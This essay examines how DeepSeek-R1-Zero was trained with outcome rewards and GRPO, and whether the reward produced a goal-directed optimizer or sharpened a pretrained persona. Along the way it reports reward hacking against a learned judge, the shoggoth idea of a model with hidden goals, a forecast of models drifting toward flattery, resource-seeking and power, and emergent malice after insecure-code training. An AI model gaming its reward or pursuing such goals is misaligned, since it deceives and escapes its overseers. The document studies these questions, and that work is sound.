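# DeepSeek-R1-Zero: Did Reward Alone Produce an Optimizer or Sharpen a Character the Base Model Could Already Play?

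## How R1-Zero was trained and what persona shaping remained

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in late 2024 and published in January 2025. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned only to predict text and rewarded it for right answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Developers usually show a chat model how an AI assistant talks before training it with rewards, but DeepSeek skipped that step. R1-Zero became known for its mathematics scores, but it also interests people who ask what kind of thing a trained language model is, because its manner had received almost no shaping before the reward training.

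Language models start with pretraining. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. A model with only this training is called a base model. It has no settled habit of answering questions. Given an exam question, it may write a solution or the next exam question, since real documents contain both.

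Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce approved replies in sample conversations. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a second model that imitates human preferences. An outcome reward is simpler and depends only on whether the final answer is right. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text, called the chain of thought, affects an outcome reward only through the answer it leads to. Zero RL means reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, without supervised fine-tuning first.

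Pretraining teaches a model to write as many different characters, because predicting a forum thread or a novel requires predicting what particular people would write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, likens a base model to an author and calls the characters it can enact "personas". The essay describes the assistant that users talk to as one of these personas, which later training brings out and refines. Persona shaping is any training or prompting that specifies which character a model should be.

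R1-Zero had very little persona shaping, which raises the question of what outcome reward builds when nobody teaches the model to be an assistant. According to the optimizer view, it builds goal-directed machinery that belongs to no persona. According to the simulacrum view, it makes the model more likely to simulate a kind of writer the base model could already simulate. Both views depend on the details of what DeepSeek did and on how much of the shaping was unplanned.

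### The base model, the template and the questions

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The base model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures come from *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025), the version of the work that *Nature* published in September 2025 with a long supplement. DeepSeek also used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn the same base into a chat model, called simply DeepSeek-V3. Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, reported that V3 Base had supervised training too, but the DeepSeek-AI Team distinguishes the two models and states that R1-Zero was trained from the base.

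There is outside evidence that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, really was a base model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 competition problems with no surrounding text, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the document. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time, which suggests that their pretraining had included something like chat data. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and Liu and colleagues describe it as "a nearly pure base model". Most attempts to reproduce R1-Zero have started from Qwen2.5, so in this respect R1-Zero itself is a better test of what reward alone can do.

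DeepSeek deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. The DeepSeek-AI Team argues that solutions written by people tend to leave out the places where the solver checked a step or reconsidered it, and that a model that imitates such solutions may never try doing either.

DeepSeek still had to get a text predictor to answer questions, so it placed each question inside a fixed template. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the original paper on the model, prints the template in full. It introduces a dialogue in which someone called User poses a problem and someone called Assistant works it out. Before replying, the Assistant "thinks about the reasoning process in the mind". The template then specifies that the reasoning goes between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The question follows under the User's name, and the template ends with the Assistant's name and a colon,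 so whatever the model writes next is the Assistant's reply.

Guo and colleagues limited their instructions to layout. They neither asked the model to reflect nor recommended a method of solving problems, because they wanted to see what would develop without such hints.

DeepSeek has said less about the training questions. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of how these models reason, lists the training data as coming from "unknown sources". The *Nature* supplement has a table of reinforcement-learning data, with 26,000 questions in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. However, the table describes the pipeline for the later model R1, and is at best a guide to the kinds of problems used to train R1-Zero. It cannot be R1-Zero's exact training set, because it is too small. R1-Zero's run took 32 questions a step for 10,400 steps, or 332,800 in total,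 which Guo and colleagues give as 1.6 passes through the data. That implies about 208,000 distinct questions, compared with 80,000 in the table.

### Sixteen answers and two rewards

The model wrote 16 answers to each question. It picked each token partly at random, so the answers differed, sometimes in wording and sometimes in the whole approach. Each training step used 32 questions, which gave 512 answers to score.

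Fixed rules scored each response. The accuracy reward depended on the final answer. In mathematics, the model had to put its result in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. In programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The format reward depended only on whether the reasoning was between its tags. The two rewards had equal weight, so a wrong answer in the correct format earned half as much as a right answer in the correct format.

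Guo and colleagues chose not to use a neural network to judge answers or individual steps. Over a long training run, they say, a model tends to find outputs that score well with such a judge without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this in other training with a helpfulness judge, when the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The choice also matters for character, because a judge trained on human ratings passes on the raters' preferences in tone and politeness as much as in substance. R1-Zero's answers were instead checked by a program that compares two numbers, which passes on no such preferences, and the format rule didn't check the words between the tags.

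### How GRPO turns scores into training

The scores went into an algorithm that DeepSeek's own researchers had proposed earlier, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a half-written answer will turn out. GRPO drops the second network and compares each answer with the others in its group. If r is the reward of one answer, its advantage A is

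A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one.

Take a question to which 4 of the 16 answers are right, with all 16 properly laid out. Four rewards are 2 and twelve are 1, so the mean is 20/16 = 1.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A right answer gets (2 − 1.25)/0.433, about +1.73. A wrong one gets (1 − 1.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The format point has vanished from the result: all 16 answers earned it, so it raises the mean and changes nothing else. Other counts of right answers, worked out in the same way, give these values:

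| Right answers out of 16 | Mean reward | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | 1.06 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 1.94 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 2.00 | 0 | none to penalize |

If every answer is wrong, as in the top row, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group contains no information about how to be right. The model can still learn the format from questions far beyond its ability. If 12 of 16 wrong answers have their tags in order and 4 do not, the 12 get an advantage of +0.58 and the other 4 get −1.73. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the *Nature* paper, made the same point about wrong answers to Science News and concluded that DeepSeek needed a decent guesser to begin with.

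GRPO can only strengthen something that the model, at that point in training, already does occasionally. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. At once in a thousand tries, it is 1.6%. Training made only 1.6 passes through the data, so each question came up once or twice, and a problem that the model almost never solved would most likely have contributed nothing directly. The model could still have started solving such a problem later if practice on easier ones had made it better in general.

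DeepSeek's failures are consistent with this. The DeepSeek-AI Team first tried the method on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on competition mathematics. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Gains came only with base models of 32 billion parameters or more. Size can't be the full explanation, though, because DeepSeek also reports a successful run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which specializes in mathematics. That model may have succeeded because it was right often enough at the start.

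The update itself has two brakes. Training computes, for each answer, the ratio between its probability under the model as it now stands and its probability under the version that wrote it. It then maximizes the average over the group of

min(ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

The clip limits how far a single batch can move the model. If ε is 0.2, for example, a good answer earns no further credit once it has become 1.2 times as likely as before. The KL term also limits change, by penalizing KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of another copy, the reference model. DeepSeek estimates it for each answer as q − log q − 1, where q is the answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the model in training. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal. For an answer twice as likely as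 under the reference model, q is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19, before multiplication by β. In a related run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight, setting β to 0.001.

This penalty tied R1-Zero to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, for only the first 400 steps. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version of the model in training, so from then on the penalty measured distance from a recent R1-Zero. The DeepSeek-AI Team explains that a model may need to move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and that refreshing the reference leaves it room to explore while keeping training stable. The penalty limited how fast the model changed but not how much it could change in total, so it gives no reason to think that R1-Zero remained close to its base model.

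GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a dead end on the way to a right result is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Kambhampati makes this objection in Science News, where he warns against concluding that a model trained this way has learned anything about the process of reasoning. Liu and colleagues found a further bias in the common form of the algorithm, which divides each answer's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58 then receives a penalty of 0.00058 per token if it runs to 1,000 tokens, but only a tenth of that if it runs to 10,000. This pushes the model toward long wrong answers. R1-Zero's answers grew during training from hundreds of tokens to thousands, which DeepSeek took as a sign that the model had learned to think for longer, but some of the growth may come from dividing by length. Liu and colleagues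 also object to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or nearly never solved, as the rows for 1 and 15 right answers in the table show.

### The run and its scores

Training ran for 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens after that. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the DeepSeek-AI Team puts the cost at $202,000, excluding pretraining of the base model.

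DeepSeek mainly tested R1-Zero on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Its pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0% in the January 2025 preprint, or 77.9% in the *Nature* version. Human contestants averaged 37.8%. When DeepSeek took the most common result among 64 answers to each problem, the preprint's figure rose to 86.7%.

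Before reinforcement learning, the model had no training in answering questions, but it already solved roughly one AIME problem in six. On MATH, an easier collection that sorts its problems into five levels, accuracy on the hardest level began near 55% and ended near 90%. So there were plenty of correct answers to reward from the first step. Liu and colleagues tested the same thing with pass@8 and found that every base model they tried, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, produced right answers often enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

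During the run, DeepSeek also noticed the model mixing languages in its reasoning and stopping to question its own work, the "aha moment" that made R1-Zero famous.

### Shaping that nobody intended

No step of this procedure rewarded R1-Zero for sounding like anyone in particular. Even so, two things could have pointed it toward a character.

The more obvious source of persona shaping is the template, which introduces a conversation, names the answering party "Assistant", and says that this party solves what people ask. Marks and colleagues point out that a base model already works as a rudimentary assistant when its input is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant. The format alone makes helpful replies the most likely continuation. They also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the current character is.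 The same direction exists in base models, before any assistant training, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same ideas, describes the Assistant at this stage as "pure roleplay".

If that is right, R1-Zero's first answers were DeepSeek-V3-Base's guess at what a problem-solving Assistant would write. The phrase about thinking "in the mind" may have narrowed the guess further, to someone who deliberates in private before speaking. Experiments by Liu and colleagues indicate that a few lines of framing can decide which of a base model's abilities appear. DeepSeek-V3-Base and Meta's Llama answered questions more often with DeepSeek's template than without it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did far worse with the template, averaging 0.0% over five mathematics tests, compared with 38.2% when it saw only the question.

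The other influence was the pretraining text. The DeepSeek-AI Team says that it built the base model from ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add machine-written text. But it also says that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have gained knowledge indirectly. The pages also contained a great deal of mathematics and code, along with, by DeepSeek's own account, a large volume of written-out reasoning. When the *Nature* paper came out, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' output, as Scientific American reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. These statements are compatible, since the company's web crawler could collect chatbot answers without the company intending it. Those answers matter for the question of persona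 because a base model trained on thousands of them learns a fairly definite style for something named "Assistant".

The dates limit what the base model could have copied from OpenAI's models. The DeepSeek-AI Team gives its knowledge cutoff as July 2024, and OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, that September. The OpenAI answers on those pages therefore presumably came from ordinary chat models and contained no long, o1-style reasoning to copy. DeepSeek also applied its method to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates, that model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard chat version of Qwen2-Math-7B. This is decent evidence that the method works without o1's reasoning to imitate, but it is little evidence about the assistant's voice. Liu and colleagues report that the pretraining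 data for the successor series, Qwen2.5-Math, included chat-model data. If Qwen2-Math's did too, that model had also been exposed to assistant text before DeepSeek trained it.

The reply to this is that neither influence trained a character into the model. The template is a prompt that supplies a role and a layout. It doesn't describe the Assistant's values or temperament, what the Assistant is, or what it would refuse to do, and people can run the model without it. Pretraining also taught the base model to write as angry forum users, textbook authors and fictional characters. Being trained on text in the assistant's voice doesn't mean the model adopted that voice, and the reward didn't favor it over the others as long as the answer was right.

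The reply describes the training signal correctly but is weaker on where training began. GRPO works only on answers that the model writes, and R1-Zero wrote all 5.3 million of its answers in response to a passage that cast it as the Assistant. The reward could therefore strengthen only what appeared in answers written as that character. Training did start from a character, though a thin one that DeepSeek did nothing to develop.

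### R1 as the contrast case

DeepSeek did train a specific character into its next model, DeepSeek-R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, and DeepSeek wanted a product, so it built R1 from the same base model in four stages.

R1's training began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand worked examples, which DeepSeek calls cold-start data. The DeepSeek-AI Team collected correct, legible answers from R1-Zero and had human annotators rewrite the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then produced more examples patterned on those rewrites, and people checked the results. The examples are in the first person because users find that more engaging. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or avoid the first person, whereas R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek writes that R1's vivid way of thinking aloud mainly reflects heuristics the company engineered, and that this style may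 lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, much as for R1-Zero, with an added reward for keeping to one language. For the third, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were correct reasoning samples from the second-stage model. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition", DeepSeek's term for questions about the model itself. Some of these came from the data used to turn DeepSeek-V3 into a chat model.

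The last stage of R1's training was another round of reinforcement learning, on general requests as well as reasoning problems. The general requests included 66,000 questions on helpfulness and 12,000 on harmlessness, and two reward models, each trained on ranked replies, scored the answers. R1-Zero's training used neither these general requests nor the reward models.

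## The view that reward produced an optimizer with no character

R1-Zero skipped the training stages that gave R1 its voice. According to the optimizer view, this makes it the clearest case of what outcome reward produces by itself. The view combines claims from DeepSeek, a foundation that runs a benchmark for AI systems, and writers on AI safety, several of whom were discussing reinforcement learning in general rather than R1-Zero. The argument is roughly that reward can create goal-directed behavior where there was none, and R1-Zero was trained with almost nothing but reward, so any lasting aim it has comes from the reward and not from a persona.

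### Goal-directed behavior without human examples

The best evidence that reward can produce an optimizer with no character comes from board games. In 2017 Google's DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go without studying human games. Its neural network started with random parameters, so its first moves were close to arbitrary. AlphaZero played against itself, and the rules of each game determined the winner. Training then made the network better at predicting the winner and more likely to choose the moves that came out best in a search through possible continuations.

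Marks and colleagues accept this evidence, although their own theory explains AI assistants through personas. They define agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. They point out that the game networks had no pretraining to draw on, so their agency can't have come from a persona. AlphaZero, for example, had never processed any human writing. Marks and colleagues don't extend this remark to R1-Zero, but the optimizer view uses it as a premise.

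DeepSeek hypothesized that a language model would develop new abilities more readily if it were free to search for its own methods. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written examples of reasoning are hard to collect at scale and pass on human cognitive biases. It also argues that training on them limits the model's performance to the level of the people who wrote them and keeps it from finding better, "non-human-like reasoning pathways".

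R1-Zero's results support only part of this. It did far better than the average human contestant on AIME without training on worked examples at this stage, but a high score doesn't show that its reasoning was unlike a person's. The passage DeepSeek chose to display from the middle of training is ordinary school algebra. The model squares both sides of an equation, interrupts itself and starts again, in what DeepSeek calls "an anthropomorphic tone". DeepSeek's argument is also about methods of solving problems, which are separate from character, since a model could find a proof no person would think of and still explain it like a patient tutor.

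### ARC Prize and the human bottleneck

ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025), an outside analysis published within days of R1-Zero's release, makes a stronger claim for the model. It argues that R1-Zero matters more than R1 because it "removes the human bottleneck". ARC Prize had supposed that companies built reasoning models by generating chains of thought, having human experts or programs label the individual steps, and training on the labels. Expert labeling is slow, and it limits progress to subjects where a company can find experts. R1-Zero needed no expert labels, and ARC Prize saw it as a prototype for scaling up AI without any human bottleneck, even in acquiring training data.

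ARC Prize tested the models on its own benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few examples of colored grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar, so that memorized answers don't help. These were the scores in January 2025:

| System | Score | Average tokens | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 14% | 11,000 | $0.11 |
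| R1 | 15.8% | 6,000 | $0.06 |
| o1, low setting | 20.5% | 7,000 | $0.43 |
| o1, high setting | 35% | 22,000 | $1.31 |
| o3-preview, low setting | 75.7% | 335,000 | $20 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a chat model that doesn't reason at length before answering, scored 5%. R1-Zero came within two points of R1, and ARC Prize concluded that human examples are unnecessary for accurate, legible reasoning in subjects where a program can reliably check the answer. ARC Prize also compares R1-Zero's 71% on AIME with about 40% for "the base DeepSeek V3". But R1-Zero scored 15.6% on AIME when its training began, so the 40% is probably the score of V3's chat version, and reward added more than ARC Prize's comparison suggests.

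ARC Prize also concluded that R1-Zero's training can create an internal "domain specific language", a programmers' term for a small language built for one kind of job, such as querying a database. ARC Prize regards ordinary language as a similar tool for reasoning, since people can learn a word in one subject and use it in another. It thinks reward alone can produce a working vocabulary for mathematics or code but can't yet find one broad enough for everything, so it expects models to need human examples to reason more generally.

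An internal language would support the optimizer view, because a model that invents a notation to earn reward isn't imitating anybody. But the evidence for one is thin. ARC Prize infers it from the similar scores of R1-Zero and R1, DeepSeek's reports of mixed languages and poor readability, and its own tests, which found little or no incoherence. Legible reasoning is what one would expect if R1-Zero were using the ordinary language it had learned in pretraining. R1-Zero also used nearly twice as many tokens as R1 and scored slightly lower, so any private notation it had wasn't compact. ARC Prize is concerned with the supply of labeled data as a bottleneck, and doesn't discuss personas or goals.

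### From reward to aims

Concluding from these results that R1-Zero is an optimizer without a character requires a further argument. Its reward depended on the final answer and the tags, so two solutions that reached the same answer received the same reward, even if one was terse and the other chatty, or they were written in different voices. Training strengthened whatever tended to come before a reward. Habits that didn't affect the score could easily drift over 10,400 steps, especially as DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model. Getting an answer the checker would accept was the one thing rewarded on every question. So if the finished model has an aim that stays the same from question to question, it should be to get such an answer, whatever voice the model is using.

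Some writers on AI safety propose a mechanism that would also push reasoning models in general toward being optimizers with no character. Suppose a model's chains of thought vary in quality around the level of a very able person. The parts of the network that learned to predict human authors will fit the weaker samples better, because the pretraining text had many authors at that level and almost none at the level of the strongest samples. Since reward favors the strongest samples, training would weaken the parts that imitate people relative to newer parts that don't.

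I doubt that this got far in R1-Zero.

R1-Zero's AIME scores were well above the human average but below those of the best contestants. Its base model was trained on web pages and e-books, which almost certainly included solutions by people who could get full marks, so R1-Zero could improve for most of its training by writing more like those people.

The argument also doesn't show that a character disappears when the reward doesn't depend on it. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so training reinforces the voice of a right answer as much as its mathematics. Suppose 8 of 16 answers to a question are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, and 8 of the 16 are in a careful, textbook-like voice. If 4 of those 8 are right and 4 wrong, their advantages cancel out, and the voice stays about as common as before. If 6 are right and 2 wrong, their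 advantages add up to +4, and training makes the voice more common. A checker that compares two numbers can therefore select a character if it is right more often than the others.

What training selects can also differ from what a model aims at. Each question gave R1-Zero a different task, such as finding a sum or writing a program. A model could do well by learning to carry out whatever task its prompt sets, with no aim that lasts beyond the question. It could also have learned to aim at correct answers, or at answers that pass the check. All three would nearly always have earned the same reward in training, so we can't tell from the training scores which one R1-Zero learned.

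### The masked shoggoth

The idea that something without a character lies beneath an AI assistant owes much of its popularity to a drawing of shoggoths, shapeless monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. The RLHF Book, an online textbook, traces the drawing to the social media user TetraspaceWest, who drew two shoggoths in December 2022, a month after the launch of ChatGPT. One represented the base model GPT-3. The other represented GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. It showed the same creature holding up a small smiley-face mask. In February 2023 another user, anthrupad, drew a version that labeled the creature as pretraining, a small human face as supervised fine-tuning, and the smiley as RLHF.

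People have used the drawing to make different claims. The blog Astral Codex Ten used it to explain that ChatGPT is a text predictor playing a helpful assistant, and that the same predictor could play Darth Vader just as well. On that reading, the creature is a simulator and needn't want anything. Marks and colleagues use "shoggoth" for a stronger view, in which the language model has agency of its own and plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons. They compare it to an actor, except that an actor has a human psychology and the shoggoth may not. It could stop playing the Assistant and pursue its own goals in a sufficiently unfamiliar situation.

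The drawing doesn't include outcome reward, though R1-Zero seems the natural place to look for such a creature because DeepSeek gave it neither the human face nor the smiley. The creature stands for pretraining, and Marks and colleagues note that researchers usually regard a model with only pretraining as a predictor with no agency of its own. So if R1-Zero has goals that belong to no persona, they most likely came from outcome reward rather than from the base model. R1-Zero also had something of a mask in training, since DeepSeek's template had it write as the Assistant.

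Marks and colleagues looked for signs of a shoggoth in Anthropic's Claude models, which do have a trained persona. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. They count such results against the stronger shoggoth views, because the model showed no more sign of goals outside a conversation than a base model does.

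Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message about a coin flip, in which heads would lead to a harmless probability problem and tails to a request for help poisoning a water supply. Sonnet wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across many variants of the test, its base model was usually close to even between the two. Sonnet's result could come from a shoggoth that had absorbed the Assistant's preferences, or from a simulator in which the Assistant's traits had leaked into other characters. The test would be less ambiguous with R1-Zero, which had no trained Assistant whose preferences could leak.

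### What happens as reinforcement learning grows

Marks and colleagues end their essay with open questions, including one about how far models will remain persona-like as reinforcement learning scales up and how anyone would notice agency that belongs to no persona. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, quoted this question in a comment under the essay and called it especially important. He explained that in *AI 2027*, reinforcement learning starts to have large effects as it begins to use more computing power than pretraining. He then pasted the scenario's account of how a model's character changes during training.

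In that account, a pretrained model has flexible machinery for simulating authors and for choosing which author to simulate. Training it as a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot fixes that choice and gives the model an identity. Training on long tasks then distorts the identity. The model may come to treat a convenient falsehood as honest, or to weigh helpfulness above honesty. It also picks up goals that are useful for many tasks, such as gaining information and resources or flattering people. At first it pursues them to be a better assistant, but working back to that reason each time takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so the model gradually stops doing so and keeps the goals. Further training makes the original identity unrecognizable. The later model in the scenario has drives such as writing code that works, and less explicit drives toward knowledge and power.

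When someone replying to Kokotajlo suggested that he was describing a shoggoth, he disagreed, writing that it was "the same Assistant stuff the whole way through". He did accept a reformulation in which something descended from the Assistant persists but looks less and less like any persona in the pretraining text. So although his account sounds like the optimizer view, he expects reward to change a character until it is unrecognizable, whereas the optimizer view holds that the machinery develops separately from any character.

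Neither the scenario nor Kokotajlo's comment is about R1-Zero, and the conditions they describe differ from those of its training. Even if every answer had run to the maximum length, R1-Zero would have written about 211 billion tokens during reinforcement learning, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion used in pretraining. Tokens are only a rough guide to computing power, but R1-Zero was clearly a long way from the point at which reinforcement learning uses more of it than pretraining. It also had no chatbot identity for training to distort. Its questions had right answers that a program could check, so flattering someone or acquiring resources would have earned it no reward.

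### Random weights and pretrained ones

The comparison with AlphaZero is the weakest step in the argument. AlphaZero started from random parameters, whereas R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and its training method could not have worked from a random start. When a weak chess player plays a copy of itself, one side can still win, so self-play provides something to learn from at any level of skill. A mathematics problem has no equally weak opponent to beat, so if all 16 answers sampled for it are wrong and badly formatted, the model learns nothing from them.

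By a rough calculation, if R1-Zero had started out choosing tokens at random, it would almost certainly have finished training without one answer marked correct. DeepSeek-V3-Base chooses among more than 100,000 possible tokens at each position, so the chance of randomly producing any particular five-token sequence at a given position would be less than 1 in 10²⁵. The whole run would have contained about 211 billion positions, even if every answer had been the longest permitted length.

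R1-Zero's first rewards therefore went to abilities that came from pretraining, including some self-reflection that Liu and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V3-Base. Pretraining had also taught the model to simulate people who pursue goals, which AlphaZero had never learned to do. Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to adapt existing machinery before it builds a replacement from nothing.

A defender of the optimizer view can reply that pretraining may only have given R1-Zero a starting point, and that reward could then have built something new. Marks and colleagues think that post-training probably can teach new abilities, and that much more of it would give agency without a persona more opportunity to develop. The evidence they cite is mixed. In one study, language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. In another, small pretrained models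 fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

The chess result makes the reply possible, but it concerns a skill, and the optimizer view needs reward to have built an aim. An aim might be much easier to build than a skill, since a model that can already solve problems only has to start doing so consistently. A more modest optimizer view could therefore drop the comparison with AlphaZero and hold that pretraining gave R1-Zero its abilities, while reward directed them toward right answers regardless of which character is speaking.

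## The view that reward sharpened a character the base model could already play

Pretraining gave R1-Zero its abilities on both the simulacrum view and the modest optimizer view, but the two differ on what the reward then selected. On the simulacrum view, DeepSeek-V3-Base could already write as many kinds of characters, including some who are good at mathematics, and the reward made one kind much more common. Any aims R1-Zero shows would be that character's and not the model's, just as a fictional detective's wish to catch a murderer is not the novelist's.

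The idea is older than R1-Zero. It began as a way of describing base models, and applying it to a model trained with outcome reward takes additional argument.

### Simulators and role play

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published *Simulators*, an essay about what kind of thing a text predictor such as OpenAI's GPT-3 is. People working on AI safety had mostly expected advanced AI to be an agent, a system whose behavior serves some goal. GPT-3 didn't match that description, because it could write a detailed plan for a smuggling operation if the prompt cast it as a smuggler, and just as readily write a character with the opposite aim. janus called the network a simulator and the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra.

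The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything a student does during an exam, but a failing grade reflects only what the student knows. janus argues that a wrong answer from GPT-3 likewise reflects the ability of one simulacrum, and that a different prompt might bring out a more capable one. If this applies to R1-Zero, its 15.6% score on AIME at the start of training was an average over the simulated writers that DeepSeek's template brought out, some of whom may have been much better.

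janus also denies that a simulator can do no better than the people whose text it learned from. The essay's example is the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to predict sequences of actions and can match the best results in its field after training on records of random behavior. DeepSeek had argued that imitating human examples limits a model to human performance. If janus is right, a solver better than anyone in the pretraining text could still be a simulacrum. This makes the simulacrum view harder to refute, because a superhuman score wouldn't count against it.

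*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied the idea to chatbots. A developer can make a chatbot from a base model by having it continue a script that begins with a short description of a character and some sample dialogue. The description fits many characters, and the model doesn't commit to one at the start. The paper illustrates this with twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it, and finally names it. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, so it can't have settled on one beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues call this a superposition of simulacra, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far.

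R1-Zero's template described the Assistant but included no sample dialogue, which left especially open what kind of character the model would play. On this view, the 16 answers to a training question could have come from 16 somewhat different writers, and the reward strengthened the ones who answered correctly.

Both works deny that the simulator has aims of its own. janus argues that if GPT were an agent that wanted only to play roles well, it should try to make text easier to predict, for example by steering toward predictable topics. Pretraining gives a model no reason to develop that habit, because the model never writes anything during pretraining whose consequences could be scored. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice underneath.

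This argument doesn't carry over to R1-Zero, because during reinforcement learning the model wrote whole answers and a program scored the results. janus associates reinforcement learning with agents and contrasts it with predictive training, and Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the base model before any reinforcement learning. Calling R1-Zero a simulator therefore requires a separate reason to think that simulation survives reward training.

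### Why a persona might survive reward training

Marks and colleagues offer such reasons in their persona selection model, published in February 2026. They claim that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text, and that later training refines its picture of one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They credit the underlying idea to janus, Shanahan and colleagues, and others. Their essay is about AI assistants and doesn't discuss R1-Zero. Applying the idea to R1-Zero therefore extends it to a model that DeepSeek never tried to give an assistant's character.

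Some of the best evidence for the persona selection model comes from cases in which narrow training changed a model broadly. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express a desire to harm people. Models trained to use archaic bird names gave 38 as the number of U.S. states. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of character would give the replies used in training. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely than most people to be malicious, and someone who uses archaic bird names is more likely to be living in the 19th century.

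Researchers also found signs of this inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training the model in ways that made it broadly malicious, they identified a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled the bad behavior. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training seems to have strengthened a type of character the model had learned in pretraining.

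These results show that training on one narrow behavior can make a model take on a whole character. They are less direct evidence about outcome reward, because the insecure-code experiments trained models on written replies, and every detail of a written reply is a clue to its author. R1-Zero's reward checked only whether the answer was right and the tags were in place, and many kinds of writer could satisfy both.

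Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to persist, one of which is that later training may mostly elicit abilities the base model already has. A base model trained on both good and bad code can write good code but often doesn't, because good code isn't always the most likely continuation. Later training can make it write good code consistently without teaching it much. The less this training adds, the more of the finished model comes from the base model, including its personas. They say it is very poorly understood whether later training does mostly elicit existing abilities, given the mixed results on encryption and chess.

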